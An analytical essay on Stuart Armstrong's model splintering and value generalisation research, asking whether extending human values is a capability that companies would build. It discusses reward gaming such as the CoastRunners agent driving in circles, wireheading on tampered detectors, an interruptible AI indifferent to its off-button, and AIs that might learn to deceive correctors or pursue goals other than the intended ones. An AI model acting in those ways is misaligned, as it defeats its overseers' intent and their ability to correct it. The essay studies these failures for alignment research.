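# Concept extrapolation and model splintering: is extending human values correctly a capability, and would the market supply it?

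## Model splintering and concept extrapolation: the basic ideas

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the situations in which people first used it to situations where the old definition no longer fits. It matters for AI because developers state an AI system's goals in concepts ("profit", "patient", "happiness"), and these can stop fitting when the system meets something new or revises its picture of the world. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher who named the problem, thinks an AI able to extend human values correctly would be both more useful and safer. Whether companies would therefore build this ability for profit is an open question, and the answer depends on what exactly the ability is.

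### Features, goals and splintering

An AI that predicts or plans uses a model of the world, which describes the world through a limited set of properties that Armstrong calls features. Pressure and temperature are features in a model of a gas, and "smiling" might be one in a model of people. The features a model needs depend on its user. In the first part of *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), Armstrong compares a doctor out walking with a geologist. The doctor sees rocks as pretty or boring, in the way or out of it. The geologist divides the same rocks far more finely, but has only crude categories for the diseases a doctor distinguishes.

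Goals are stated in the same terms. "Make money", "save lives" and "increase human happiness" refer to money, lives and happiness as a model represents them, and these do not appear in an atom-by-atom description of the world. A reward function, the formula that scores an AI's results in training, also takes features as inputs and returns a number. Whoever writes one relies on those features to keep referring to the same things.

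Developers can train a system on only a sample of situations. An input unlike that sample is out of distribution, as a night-time photograph is for a classifier trained only on daylight ones. *Beyond the human training distribution* applies this idea to people, whose distribution is the range of real and imagined situations about which they have firm or vague preferences. Its example is an AI chief executive that learns to raise a company's share price and then tries something far weirder than anyone had in mind.

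Armstrong, in *Generalised models*, a series of posts that he began in 2020, gave the name model splintering to what happens when an AI or a person moves to a new model in which the old features, or a goal built on them, no longer apply. A richer model does not always cause it. Take a sorting task with two invented kinds of object. A rube is a red, smooth cube that stays dark at night and contains palladium; a blegg is a blue, furred egg that glows and contains vanadium. An AI earns a point for every red object. So long as every red object is also a smooth cube, a point per red object, a point per smooth object and a point per cube all give the same total, and the AI can add shape and texture to its model without any harm to the goal. Then a red object with fur turns up. The rules that used to agree now disagree, and nothing in the training data favours one of them. Armstrong, in the slides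 *“Generalised” models*, has a nastier specimen, red and dark like a rube but a furred egg full of vanadium. (He also has a mathematical version, in which a model consists of features, environments and a probability distribution.)

Concept extrapolation is the repair for model splintering, which Stuart Armstrong defined in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, as "what you do to extend the concept across that divide". *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts, treats it as a skill that people have to some degree and that an aligned AI would need more of, enough to handle cases as extreme as defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields.

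### Energy, temperature and honour

Before Einstein, physicists gave a body of mass m moving at speed v a kinetic energy of ½mv². Special relativity gives it a total energy of mc²/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, and at everyday speeds that is very nearly mc² + ½mv². The first term stays constant as long as the body keeps its mass, so an AI with the goal of saving energy in 1890 could have carried that goal through the revolution in physics with hardly any adjustment. Energy had one clear successor. Armstrong's explanation is that physics turned out to have a simple underlying structure which the older concepts approximated, so that the extension was in a sense already there. He grants that physicists may have discarded rival successors along the way, and that energy in general relativity may be an exception. (For an arbitrary curved spacetime, physicists have no agreed definition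 of total energy.)

The older idea of temperature has developed into two concepts. Physicists now define temperature as the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with the system's overall state. The other concept is felt warmth, which neuroscience studies and which people mean when they say "It feels hot today." The two can differ, as on any cold morning when a steel railing feels colder than the wooden bench beside it although a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The goal "keep the guests warm" is about felt warmth, while "keep the vaccine cold" is about physical temperature, so here the purpose of the goal determines which concept to use.

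Honour has splintered into many concepts, and nothing settles which of them is the right extension of the original. Armstrong imagines that Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, with honour as a term in its reward function. The word has covered reputation, chastity, vengeance, a code of conduct, a right to precedence and personal integrity, among other things, and honour cultures differ over its meaning. Yet most people in an honour culture would have felt that honour was a single, well-defined thing. Armstrong warns against telling Homer to use modern concepts instead, because those will splinter too, and asks how Homer could best have extended his own concepts.

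Armstrong argues that gender is partway through the same process. In middle-class Victorian England, anyone who knew that a person wore dresses in public could predict whether that person voted, owned property after marriage or ran a household. By the 1960s, the same fact predicted much less. Happiness will probably be next. A happy person today usually has friends, health, a sense of identity and continuous experience, but an AI might create a world in which these no longer go together. Armstrong thinks people will have to choose whether a mind without continuous experience could be happy, because there is no answer to discover. But he insists that some answers are clearly worse than others, and that statues of happy people should not count as happy.

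People have ways to make such choices. *Reward splintering for AI design* considers the case in which smiles no longer track the inner feeling of happiness, and recommends following the feeling, since people value happiness as an inner state. For harder cases it turns to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's preferences, such as for consistency, simplicity, respect for the individual, or analogy with other values. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* compares this process to what philosophers already do. Their intuitions about familiar cases serve as training data, and they adjust intuitions and general principles until the two fit, a state called reflective equilibrium. Two philosophers can reach different conclusions this way. For a concept like honour, then, a "correct" extension can only mean one that people would accept on reflection, and there may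 be several.

Armstrong's favourite moral example is more hopeful. He sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of "all men are created equal", although the men who wrote the phrase did not intend it. The example is somewhat weaker as evidence because the people who now call the extension a success grew up with its results.

### From a repainted car to a new physics

Strictly speaking, a car with a new coat of paint is a new situation. Armstrong puts it at one end of a continuum, where the old concept has one trivial extension (it is still a car). At the other end are changes of ontology, meaning changes in the kinds of things that exist according to a model, where it may be quite unclear what to do. Filan saw a difficulty with treating all of this as one phenomenon, because the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that keeps growing, reaches a record length almost every day, so concepts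 would be splintering all the time. Armstrong accepted this conclusion. He answered that the possible extensions of a concept keep multiplying but the useful and acceptable ones do not, and that very few people care about blockchains for their own sake.

That answer relies on value extrapolation, which is concept extrapolation for the concepts on which goals, preferences or reward functions rest. There are few such concepts, but they can't be changed as freely as others. A scientist, or an AI whose only goal is good prediction, can discard a concept that no longer helps. Physicists did this with the Greek elements. They kept the prediction that a rock falls through water, but Armstrong finds no real modern successor to air and fire as the Greeks understood them. Empirical generalisation means updating features in this way, based on how well they help to predict and influence the world. But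 an AI that looks after humans cannot drop the concept "human" when it starts to model the world in atoms. It needs another concept, or a mixture of concepts, to fill that role, and no experiment can show that it has the right one.

Suppose an AI's reward rises as detectors around the world report less carbon dioxide. Once the AI can tamper with the detectors, their readings may no longer match the actual carbon dioxide level. To make predictions, the AI only has to represent both the readings and the actual level, but to pursue a goal, it must also decide which of them the reward was about. An AI that decides on the readings is wireheading, which means it secures the reward signal without reducing carbon dioxide.

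### From one imperfect model to the next

Armstrong studies the step from one imperfect model to the next, whereas much theoretical work on AI asks how closely a real system approximates an ideal. A standard ideal is AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. Armstrong takes his approach to values mainly because nobody has an ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover a complete system of morality and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither camp has anything a programmer could implement. People do recognise improvements to the rules of thumb they already have, and Armstrong wants to build on that ability.

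He also thinks that the ideal approach doesn't flag the change from one model to another. When AIXI's observations stop fitting classical physics and begin to fit quantum mechanics, it shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation. Nothing in the algorithm marks this shift as the time to ask what "person" or "energy" now refers to. Focusing on the transition does mark it, which gives an AI a natural point to become cautious or ask a human. The task may also be easier, because nobody needs a morality valid in every possible universe. Similarly, a robot that sorts rubes from bleggs only has to handle the odd objects that reach it.

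Armstrong points out in the 2020 post that an AI can miss splintering when its model changes in small steps. Suppose every red object in training is a cube, and the AI is rewarded for counting red objects while it records only colour. It then enters the wider world, still recording only colour, and later begins to record shape as well. At each step it is natural to keep counting red objects. But a direct comparison of the training world with the wider one, shape included, shows that the reward might have been for counting cubes. Armstrong therefore wants an AI to check for splintering against a model of its original training environment rather than the latest revision.

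One commenter on the post thought that Armstrong had conflated two problems. Suppose developers train a classifier on photographs of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by colour. They then show it white cats and black dogs. The classifier is now out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before. The commenter suggested that going out of distribution happens to a system, while splintering is something a learning system does to itself, and added that in most deep neural networks the set of features never changes.

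Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since insights about one situation may apply to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because developers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by improving the environment or detecting the drift, whereas dangerous revisions call for changes to the learning system itself. The commenter agreed that the remedies may be much the same once a problem has occurred, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was mostly interested in remedies an agent could apply by itself, ideally without a shutdown.

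The commenter has a point about the 2020 wording, because that definition requires a new model. But the cat classifier needs the same repair as the rube sorter. Someone, or some mechanism, has to notice that colour and species no longer correlate and work out which of them the labels stood for. By 2022 Armstrong was using the term more broadly, to include the repainted car. In that broader sense, splintering can begin with a change in either the situation or the model.

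### Capability and alignment

A capability is something a system can do, whatever goal it serves. Alignment is how closely a system's goals and conduct match what the people concerned intend or value. A medical system might predict without error which treatment a patient would choose after a full explanation, and still steer patients towards the most expensive one. Armstrong makes this distinction in the second part of *Value generalisation theory of change*, between an AI that knows which course humans would consider best and an AI that follows it. He hopes to close the gap with what he calls explicit generalisation, a dedicated mechanism that extends the features themselves and that developers can build into an AI's goals. His larger claim, that one ability serves both capability and alignment, depends heavily on that mechanism.

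"The people concerned" may include people other than the customer. An AI can do exactly what its buyer wants and still harm a stranger. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and the seller.

### Chronology

Armstrong wrote the 2020 post as a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. By 2022 he was working on concept extrapolation at Aligned AI, a for-profit company. He explained the company's aim with the example of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The AI might conclude that its makers want more happy people, or that they want more videos. The goal of more videos fits the training better, but the AI will be safer if it considers that its makers may have meant happy people and pursues both goals.

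In 2023 the company's researchers published a paper on CoinRun, a simple platform game. Agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right, and ignored the coin when experimenters moved it. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Armstrong returned to the subject in August 2026 under the name "value generalisation". *Value Generalisation Program* collects posts on how to give AI systems explicit value generalisation. The second part of Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, dated 31 August, discusses how a small research team might carry out the plan.

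## Armstrong's case that one ability serves both capability and alignment

In a question-and-answer session in March 2022, the year he co-founded Aligned AI, Armstrong made his boldest claim, that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". He thought it necessary because people want AI to bring about a safe and flourishing world. He later told Filan that none of those words has a rigorous definition that covers every future an AI might create. *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* argues that it is almost sufficient because an AI with this ability could draw correct conclusions from human data that define human values only imperfectly. This would remove much of the difficulty, since developers will never have perfect data.

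One reader complained that Armstrong hinted at an exciting development without explaining it. Another couldn't see how the idea differed from coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky under which an AI would do what people would want if they were smarter, knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky's proposal extrapolates the person and then takes the values from the result. He prefers to extend the values themselves, because idealising somebody could drift towards a bad end point. The methods do differ, but in 2022 Armstrong had little evidence that his would work.

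### The argument in five premises

His posts of 2026 supply most of the missing argument. It comes to this:

1. People cannot state their values precisely enough to cover every situation that a powerful AI might meet or bring about.
2. Most known alignment failures are failures to extend a concept into such a situation.
3. Nobody can split alignment into simpler problems that avoid this one.
4. Users cannot trust an assistant with real authority unless it can extend their wishes to new situations, so without this ability much of its usefulness goes to waste.
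5. The ability helps only if developers can build it into an AI's goals, and for that they need an explicit mechanism.

If the first three claims hold, alignment requires value extrapolation. The fourth adds a commercial reason to want it, and the fifth narrows down what kind would be sufficient.

The premise that people cannot fully state their values has support outside Armstrong's work. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) argues that an AI cannot stay robustly aligned merely by optimising towards a formal statement of value, whether that is a reward function, a list of constitutional principles or a model of learned preferences. Two of his reasons are also problems for Armstrong: Hume's point that facts about behaviour do not entail conclusions about what ought to happen, and Isaiah Berlin's view that human values are many and have no common scale. If both are right, no algorithm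 can compute the correct extension of "honour" from records of what people said and did. Armstrong can accept this, since he thinks extending values involves moral choices, but it means his mechanism will always need something besides data, such as meta-preferences or a person to ask.

Armstrong's argument doesn't depend on anyone writing definitions, so it still applies to language models, which learn concepts such as "suffering" from vast amounts of human writing. Their training data covers only some situations, and a model must still extend "suffering" to an imperfect computer copy of somebody's mind. Someone could accept this premise but deny that it matters any more, given how much models already learn without definitions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that some researchers now think the field is most of the way to solving alignment. David Dalrymple, a programme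 director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming that alignment research makes no further progress.

### Alignment failures as failed extensions

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people wanted it to track once somebody optimises for it. Armstrong sees this as a failure to extend the measure from the environment where developers chose it to a new one where it has become a target. He treats other standard failures in the same way. Symbol grounding, the problem of tying a symbol to the thing it stands for, fails when the tie held only under the original conditions. In wireheading, the AI treats the reward signal as the goal instead of as information about the goal. Adversarial examples are inputs that an opponent builds to separate a formal feature from the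 concept behind it.

He adds that a strong optimiser will actively search for states of the world in which its nominal score is very high, and in those states the score tends to diverge from the intended result. So a definition that is nearly right can still fail badly, because optimising the score tends to lead the AI to the cases where the definition is wrong.

This premise is weak because its description fits almost anything. If every wrong action in a new situation counts as a failed extension, the premise is close to true by definition. Some failures still fall outside it. A developer can deliberately give an AI a harmful goal. An AI can also work out the intended extension correctly but pursue something else, which is the failure many alignment researchers worry about most.

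Grouping the failures together is useful only if one kind of repair works on several of them. Armstrong outlined such a repair to Filan, using his example of an AI trained on videos of happy people. The goal of happy people fits the training data less well than the goal of more videos, but for an AI with a good model of the world, it still fits far better than goals about stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. If the AI could recognise wireheading hypotheses and rule them out, the intended goal might be the next best fit. Developers could then point to some happy humans instead of writing a very long definition of happiness. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proven it.

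### Attempts to split the problem

Armstrong has worked for years on methods for solving individual parts of alignment separately. He thinks these methods succeed only by being very limited. An AI confined to a box can safely answer only narrow questions, and a low-impact AI can carry out only specific tasks in specific set-ups. A third design makes an AI indifferent to whether its operators switch it off in one particular way. This AI will not try to stop them, but it has no reason to help them, and Armstrong points out that it might melt down the off-button to make a commemorative coin. The operators wanted an AI that respects the button's purpose, and to do that in a new situation, it would have to extend the concept of being interruptible.

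Armstrong's longest example is about human feedback. Suppose an AI must act on the uncoerced judgement of a reliably informed person. This condition looks simple, but applying it involves a good part of human ethics. A list of the expected positions of every atom would be accurate but useless, so the AI has to summarise and judge which details matter, including whether to mention possible suffering in insects. Deciding what counts as "uncoerced" is no easier. A gun to the head is coercion, but people would want an AI to tell them "Do this or your child dies; no time to explain" if it were true. They would not want that from an AI that had arranged the danger, or had let it develop when it could have stepped in earlier.

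These cases show that limited methods run into questions of extension at their edges. They don't show that every method needs the full ability, and Armstrong grants that some method might, in theory, manage with a partial one, which he expects it would do by bringing human judgement into the system. The obvious candidate is scalable oversight, a family of techniques for helping people supervise AIs stronger than themselves. In one version, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person decides. Armstrong says he broke early versions of the idea a few times, mainly by attacking the assumption that one debater's gain is always the other's loss, and that these breaks were easy to patch. He concludes that a system in which people can find no flaw may still be unsafe, especially after a lot of patching. That is fair, but the same history also shows a method improving under attack. The premise that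 every method needs the full ability is a reasonable suspicion from someone who has tried the alternatives. His argument depends heavily on it, because without it developers might align an AI by other means.

### Powerful, or trusted

The technology already allows people to give a language model their passwords, email and bank access, along with a short note about what they want. Armstrong argues that they lack the trust to do so because they cannot rely on the model in situations that its training and instructions did not cover. A good human assistant notices when something is new, works out which of the employer's preferences apply to it, and either acts or asks a well-phrased question. An AI that could do this would keep working "until it is uncertain, not until it fails". Each answer would teach it more about its user, so it would ask less often and the user could delegate more to it.

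He thinks such a product would not have to settle fundamental questions in ethics. An agent acting for someone mostly needs to follow the ethics of its role, which means not defrauding or deceiving people, following the law, serving its principal, and asking when unsure. People with very different moral theories agree on most of these duties.

In 2026 Armstrong denied that AI needs value extrapolation to become powerful. He believes that AIs could become very powerful without explicit generalisation, and that many companies are in effect betting on it. But he claims that people could not trust such systems, and so could not get the full use out of them.

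If a system needed this ability to be powerful, every leading laboratory would have to develop it or fall behind. But if the ability is needed only to earn users' trust, a company can instead sell a powerful system with narrow permissions and a human supervisor, or sell to customers who will accept the risk. Trust also depends on what users can observe. A user who sees an assistant handle a hundred unfamiliar requests well may give it access to their bank account, although those requests reveal little about how it would behave in a very strange case. The commercial premise is therefore plausible for errors that users notice, but much weaker for errors that they don't.

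### Naive, guided and explicit generalisation

Armstrong distinguishes three ways in which a system can apply its concepts to new situations. In naive generalisation, the system applies the categories it learned in training without changing them. His example is an image classifier whose training photographs of wolves were all taken on snow, so it labels any animal against a pale background a wolf. In guided generalisation, people watch the system and keep correcting it, so the judgement comes from them. In explicit generalisation, the system extends its concepts robustly without depending on such corrections.

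Armstrong doubts that guided generalisation will turn into the explicit kind by itself. People are supplying value judgements that the system failed to reach, and he sees no reason to expect that after enough corrections it will suddenly start reaching them. It might learn to deceive people first. He trusts scaling even less, because a larger model might work out what people would want and still pursue something else.

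Armstrong describes explicit generalisation in two ways that are not equivalent. The first is about performance. The system generalises robustly, much as humans do, and human oversight is helpful but not essential. The second, which underlies *Value generalisation theory of change*, is about mechanism. A dedicated algorithm uses the old features and the evidence that they have broken down to produce new ones. A neural network could meet the first description without the second if it extended concepts well by some process that nobody could isolate. A dedicated algorithm could also work directly on features but generalise badly.

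Humans seem to generalise well without a visible mechanism. Armstrong says that people do it semi-instinctively, do not really understand how, and could not write it down as code. The human case therefore cannot show that good generalisation needs an explicit mechanism. His argument that aligned AI must handle new situations in a human-like way supports describing the ability by its performance. The case for his particular research programme needs the mechanism, which he supports with a separate argument that developers must be able to check the ability and build it into an AI's goals. This is an argument from caution and does not prove that other routes fail.

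### Noticing, choosing and deciding

The research programme has three stages. In the first, an AI learns to notice when a situation is unlike those its values were trained on, and to stop. Almost every situation is new in some way, so the AI must recognise which differences matter to its values. A delivery robot can ignore an unfamiliar brand of van, but it should probably stop for a person lying in the road in an unfamiliar costume. Armstrong thinks this stage alone would give companies a feature they could sell.

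In the second stage, the AI works out which concepts apply. Armstrong regards this as a large part of the skill, because whoever describes a situation can often determine the verdict. Leaving out the central facts can make a loving relationship sound like slavery, or slavery sound ideal. An AI that chose concepts well could also ask people better questions, because it could explain what was at stake.

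Armstrong tried a small test of this on Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5. The test disguised the old story in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken as a counterexample. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is small, pale and a bit stupid, and therefore not a real human. Claude defended the fellow's humanity. It noticed the resemblance to the Diogenes story and suggested that the objector should have fetched a plucked bird, but it did not consider that the "fellow" might be one.

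This is one prompt to one model, and Armstrong admits that the wording was misleading, since "fellow" usually means a person. A commenter objected that anyone who watched Diogenes would have seen a chicken, whereas the model received only a few words. The model may have failed because it lacked evidence rather than skill. Still, a careful reader might have asked what the fellow was, and Armstrong wants an AI to ask for missing information.

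In the third stage, the AI balances the relevant concepts, reaches a decision, and repeats the process to criticise and improve that decision, with outside help. Armstrong considers language models good at the balancing, because they can apply a dozen ethical theories to a case and lay out the drawbacks. But he objects that they tend to accept the description they are given, whereas people keep checking whether the terms fit while they argue, and will break off a debate to dispute a word.

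### The asymmetry between values and capabilities

Armstrong thinks that work on extending values will also make AI more capable, while work on capabilities will not deliver the ability to extend values. He gives two informal reasons for the second half in *Value generalisation theory of change*. One is the freedom to drop concepts, which an AI has when it only predicts but not when its goal is to avoid human suffering. The other is that an AI with unlimited computation and observations could eventually work out everything empirical, whereas moral choices do not come free with observations. (He also defends the asymmetry formally.)

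Armstrong argues that this ability serves capability because nobody can extend a value without learning a lot about the world. To get from "smiling" to happiness, for example, an AI must find out how smiles relate to feelings, hormones, changes in the brain and what people report, and which of these can vary without the others. It must also learn how to influence each one, because a candidate goal that suddenly becomes very easy to achieve is probably a bad proxy. All of this is useful for other purposes. An algorithm that can extend "happiness" when its model of the world changes could do the same for any intermediate goal, such as making money. Armstrong promises to search "ruthlessly" for a version without this side effect but is not optimistic. He would therefore do the research early, while AIs are still weak enough to control and easier to modify.

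One commenter did not expect the research to improve capabilities by much. Nobody has measured the effect, and it may be hard to measure before the mechanism exists.

The other half of the asymmetry is too strong if it means that capability gains give no help at all. Armstrong says value work spreads into capabilities because extending a value takes detailed knowledge of the world, and a more capable AI has more of that knowledge. He made a similar point to Filan in 2022, saying that an AI with a good world model can easily find the hypothesis about real happy people, and that the world model also determines which features can vary separately. A better world model therefore helps an AI see the possible extensions of a goal, but it may not select among them or make the AI pursue the one that people would choose. In this weaker form the asymmetry is quite plausible, and it still matters for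 the market, because a company could improve its models' predictions for years without getting value extrapolation as a by-product.

### Pre-aligned AI

Armstrong's most ambitious proposal is pre-aligned AI, whose morality would improve as its capabilities did. Such a system would have both a moral version of a concept like "human", for beings that deserve moral consideration, and an empirical version, for a category that helps explain the world. As the AI learned, it would keep the two linked, even if "human" stopped being a single useful category in its world model. Armstrong compares it to a naive but highly moral child who is taught to value all human beings and gradually learns what they are.

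To show how this would hinder misuse, he gives the example of a criminal who wants an AI to write phishing emails. At first the criminal can present the job as copy-editing. As the AI learns more, the criminal has to change the story, perhaps to marketing or to producing examples for a phishing filter. Eventually the AI understands that the emails are going to real people who are losing money, and refuses. The criminal can then get his emails only by keeping the AI ignorant, while an honest user can let it learn as fast as it can.

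One commenter asked what architecture would make morality increase with capabilities, how developers would verify that the AI's actions met its moral goals, and whether the approach would be like putting a smaller model inside a larger one to steer it. Armstrong answered that the guarantee would come "by construction and by design". He wrote that with a good theory of generalisation and a good algorithm, developers could test, and to some extent prove, that an AI extends human values at least as well as any human would, and then use those values as its goals. Another commenter asked for concrete examples of the research. Armstrong would not share all the details, but he ruled out simply training a model on transcripts of people reasoning about unfamiliar moral problems. He said such transcripts would help mainly with the final stage, because people do not notice novelty by thinking it through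 in words.

Armstrong's first answer, pre-aligned AI, assumes that developers already have a working value extrapolator, so it is no evidence that they can build one. A buyer might also cut the moral part out of the code. As an extreme measure to prevent this, Armstrong suggests fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them but currently slows computation enormously. He also hopes for a design in which removing the morality would break the empirical abilities, but he has not published one.

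The phishing example raises two further doubts. The criminal can use an ordinary AI if he can get one, so the proposal protects his victims only to the extent that pre-aligned systems replace ordinary ones. Tying moral and empirical concepts together also preserves mistakes as readily as good judgement. An AI that attached "human" to the wrong category early on would get better at pursuing that category as it learned more.

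### One ability or a collection

"Value generalisation" may not refer to a single ability. Armstrong thinks it belongs to a broader skill, strong generalisation, which he describes as something of a bucket category that includes situational awareness, symbol grounding, long-range planning, anomaly detection and several other abilities. In another sense, he regards strong generalisation as exactly one thing, which is whatever lets people pursue an objective in a novel situation without losing track of what is going on.

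In *Value generalisation theory of change*, Armstrong concedes that his case rests on a judgement call that it makes sense to group these problems and tackle them as one goal. He calls this the true crux and proposes to settle it by attempting the project and seeing whether the framework succeeds quickly or "falls apart into disparate disconnected problems".

Armstrong's own account contains some evidence that the ability is a collection of skills rather than a single one. He considers language models good at weighing concepts and poor at noticing that a description doesn't fit, which means one part of the ability can exist without another. Researchers also study several of the parts separately. In 2022 Armstrong listed out-of-distribution detection, transfer learning, reward modelling and other fields as overlapping with his own. The parts might still share a mechanism, as reading and writing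 do in people, even though some patients lose one and keep the other.

Whether there is one ability or several matters a good deal to what companies would build for profit. If there is one, a company that develops it to stop its assistant from wrecking a customer's files also gets an AI that can extend the concept of "human suffering" to new kinds of mind. If there are several, the company can build only the one that protects the files.

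### Do language models lack strong generalisation?

Armstrong claims that strong generalisation is uniquely human and that language models will probably not develop it. He thinks they recombine vast amounts of training data in clever ways, while engineers patch the gaps. This would explain why experts, who supply the missing judgement, get much more out of a model than amateurs do. It would also explain how models can succeed on almost any benchmark but do less well in the real world.

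Recent results challenge this view. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April 2026, gave the best frontier model a score of 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that OpenAI's newest flagship model scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9% with another harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

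The gap between the two scores partly supports Armstrong. He describes harnesses as guide rails that engineers build to make a model reliable within a given task, and here a different harness accounts for 37 percentage points. But the standard harness is not tailored to any one company's model, and 62.7% on unfamiliar games is much better than naive generalisation. His other reply is about training data. He notes in *Value generalisation theory of change* that a well-trained image model could pass the wolf test merely because it had seen enough wolves and dogs, in which case the test would no longer contain anything new. Developers may likewise have trained their models on many similar games. That is possible, but the same reply could be made about any result, so it carries little weight until somebody specifies a test to which it would not apply. Armstrong wants benchmarks that control what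 information and methods an algorithm can use, which would be a first step towards such a test.

Armstrong offered self-driving cars as evidence for his view in a discussion with a commenter. He wrote that fully autonomous cars don't exist because the AI cannot generalise consistently to novel situations, so people must keep overseeing it. The example is less clear than he suggests, since robotaxis already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, though remote staff help when they run into difficulty. Another commenter thought household robots were a better test than most benchmarks, because homes are full of surprises and there is little training data for them. The same commenter judged that language models generalise worse than people, but that the gap is smaller than many people suppose. Armstrong remarked that both sides can see the evidence as strong confirmation of their views.

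As a further objection, one commenter argued that language models absorb human psychology along with human knowledge from human writing, so their values should extend to about as wide a range of situations as people's own. Like people, they would become uncertain in situations no society has faced. On this account, models already extrapolate values about as well as people do, though imperfectly, and later training can damage this ability. If so, the ability came from ordinary work on building better models, and Armstrong's asymmetry fails for at least this kind of AI.

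ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle that question. Its designers chose an aim for each game, and the software registers whether the player has reached it, but no such check exists for whether a new kind of mind can suffer. The results do weaken the claim that language models cannot cope with novelty, since an assistant must also work out aims that its user has not stated.

Armstrong says that his programme doesn't depend on his being right about language models. If they do develop strong generalisation, he would worry less that his research adds to their capabilities, because they would get those capabilities anyway. He would also consider the research more urgent, because explicit value generalisation should be in place before AIs become good at the empirical kind. This is consistent as an argument about safety, but strong generalisation would weaken the commercial argument, because a company whose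 ordinary models already handled most new situations to its customers' satisfaction would have little reason to pay for a separate mechanism.

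## Formal evidence on what observation can settle about values

Armstrong first gave informal reasons for his claim that better prediction will not deliver value extrapolation. He has also worked on the mathematics, which bears on how much of extending a value an AI can do simply by learning more about the world. Companies have reason to pay for that learning whatever they think about alignment, because it also improves almost everything else the AI does.

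### From ideal gases to real ones

In 2020 Armstrong defined a generalised model as a set F of features, a set E of environments and a probability distribution Q. An environment is a combination of feature values for which the model should hold. Q lets anyone who knows some features work out what the others probably are.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is a model of this kind. Its features are the pressure P, the volume V, the temperature T and the amount of gas n in moles (R is a constant). Its environments exclude the very high pressures and very low temperatures at which the law fails. Under this law, one mole of any gas in a one-litre flask at 300 kelvin has a pressure of 24.9 bar.

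The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, corrects the ideal gas law for the attraction between molecules (a) and the volume they take up (b), both of which depend on the gas. For one mole in a litre at 300 kelvin, it gives a pressure of 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. These conditions are therefore a single environment in the ideal gas model but a different environment for each gas in the van der Waals model.

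Armstrong calls a new model a refinement of an old one if two conditions hold. First, there must be a map q from the new model's environments to the old model's that reaches every old environment. For the gases, q drops a and b. Second, the new Q must do at least as well as the old Q on questions in the old terms, by some standard such as accuracy or simplicity.

A reward can carry over to a new model in a similar way. If R is a reward on the old environments, a reward R* on the new ones is a refactoring of R when R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every new environment e that q maps back to an old one. For example, a controller that has to keep a tank below 20 bar can keep the same goal, because pressure is still a feature in the new model. Only the temperature at which it must vent each gas changes. A problem arises when the new model also covers environments with no counterpart in the old one, such as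 a red cube with fur, and two natural refactorings of the old reward disagree about them. In Armstrong's formal definition, a reward splinters when it has no unique natural refactoring.

"Natural" here mostly means simple. Without that requirement, every goal would splinter constantly, because someone can always write a reward that counts every red object except the one that arrived this morning, and that reward matches the old one on all past cases. Armstrong recognized this in 2020 and did not claim that his terms were precise.

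Armstrong later recast the models as a category, a mathematical structure of objects and arrows between them. The models are the objects, and translations between models are the arrows. He told Filan that this reassured him that any change of ontology would fit the framework. But he added that such universality is easy to achieve in mathematics, and that he could easily construct toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He thought that whether it succeeds for people's values was mainly a matter for experiment.

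### What an AI has to carry across

In Armstrong's 2026 definitions, whether features are useful depends on the goal. The definitions use a set of possible worlds with a probability distribution over them, and a list F of yes-or-no features that represents each world as a string of zeros and ones. A utility function U scores the worlds themselves. The features in F are useful for maximising U if there is a utility function u on the strings such that policies which succeed or fail by u also succeed or fail by U. An agent with useful features can plan entirely in terms of the strings.

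A goal can be stated in features that are not useful in this sense. The score in Pac-Man is enough to define an objective, but a player who saw only the score would not know where the ghosts were.

Now let h be the agent's history of observations, including some odd ones which suggest that its model has splintered. The two kinds of generalisation, when an algorithm works on the features directly, are then:

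- Empirical generalisation: (F, h) → F′
- Value generalisation: (F, u, h) → (F′, u′)

Empirical generalisation has to produce new features F′ that are useful for maximising the original goal. Value generalisation has to produce both the features and a new goal u′ defined in terms of them. An agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned that it could score more by driving in circles than by finishing the course. Learning this is empirical generalisation, while recognising that nobody wanted the agent to drive in circles is part of value generalisation.

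By these definitions, if F′ is useful for maximising U, then a suitable u′ exists. The empirical algorithm has therefore already found terms in which the goal could be stated correctly, but it does not identify which statement is correct. So the formal difference between the two kinds of generalisation is the selection of u′. A very small case best shows how hard that selection is and what input it needs.

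### Smiles and captions

Armstrong described to Filan an AI that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and all the rest have "sad", and the AI gets a reward for the first kind. Then the AI learns to change the text. Aligned AI built its HappyFaces benchmark on this case.

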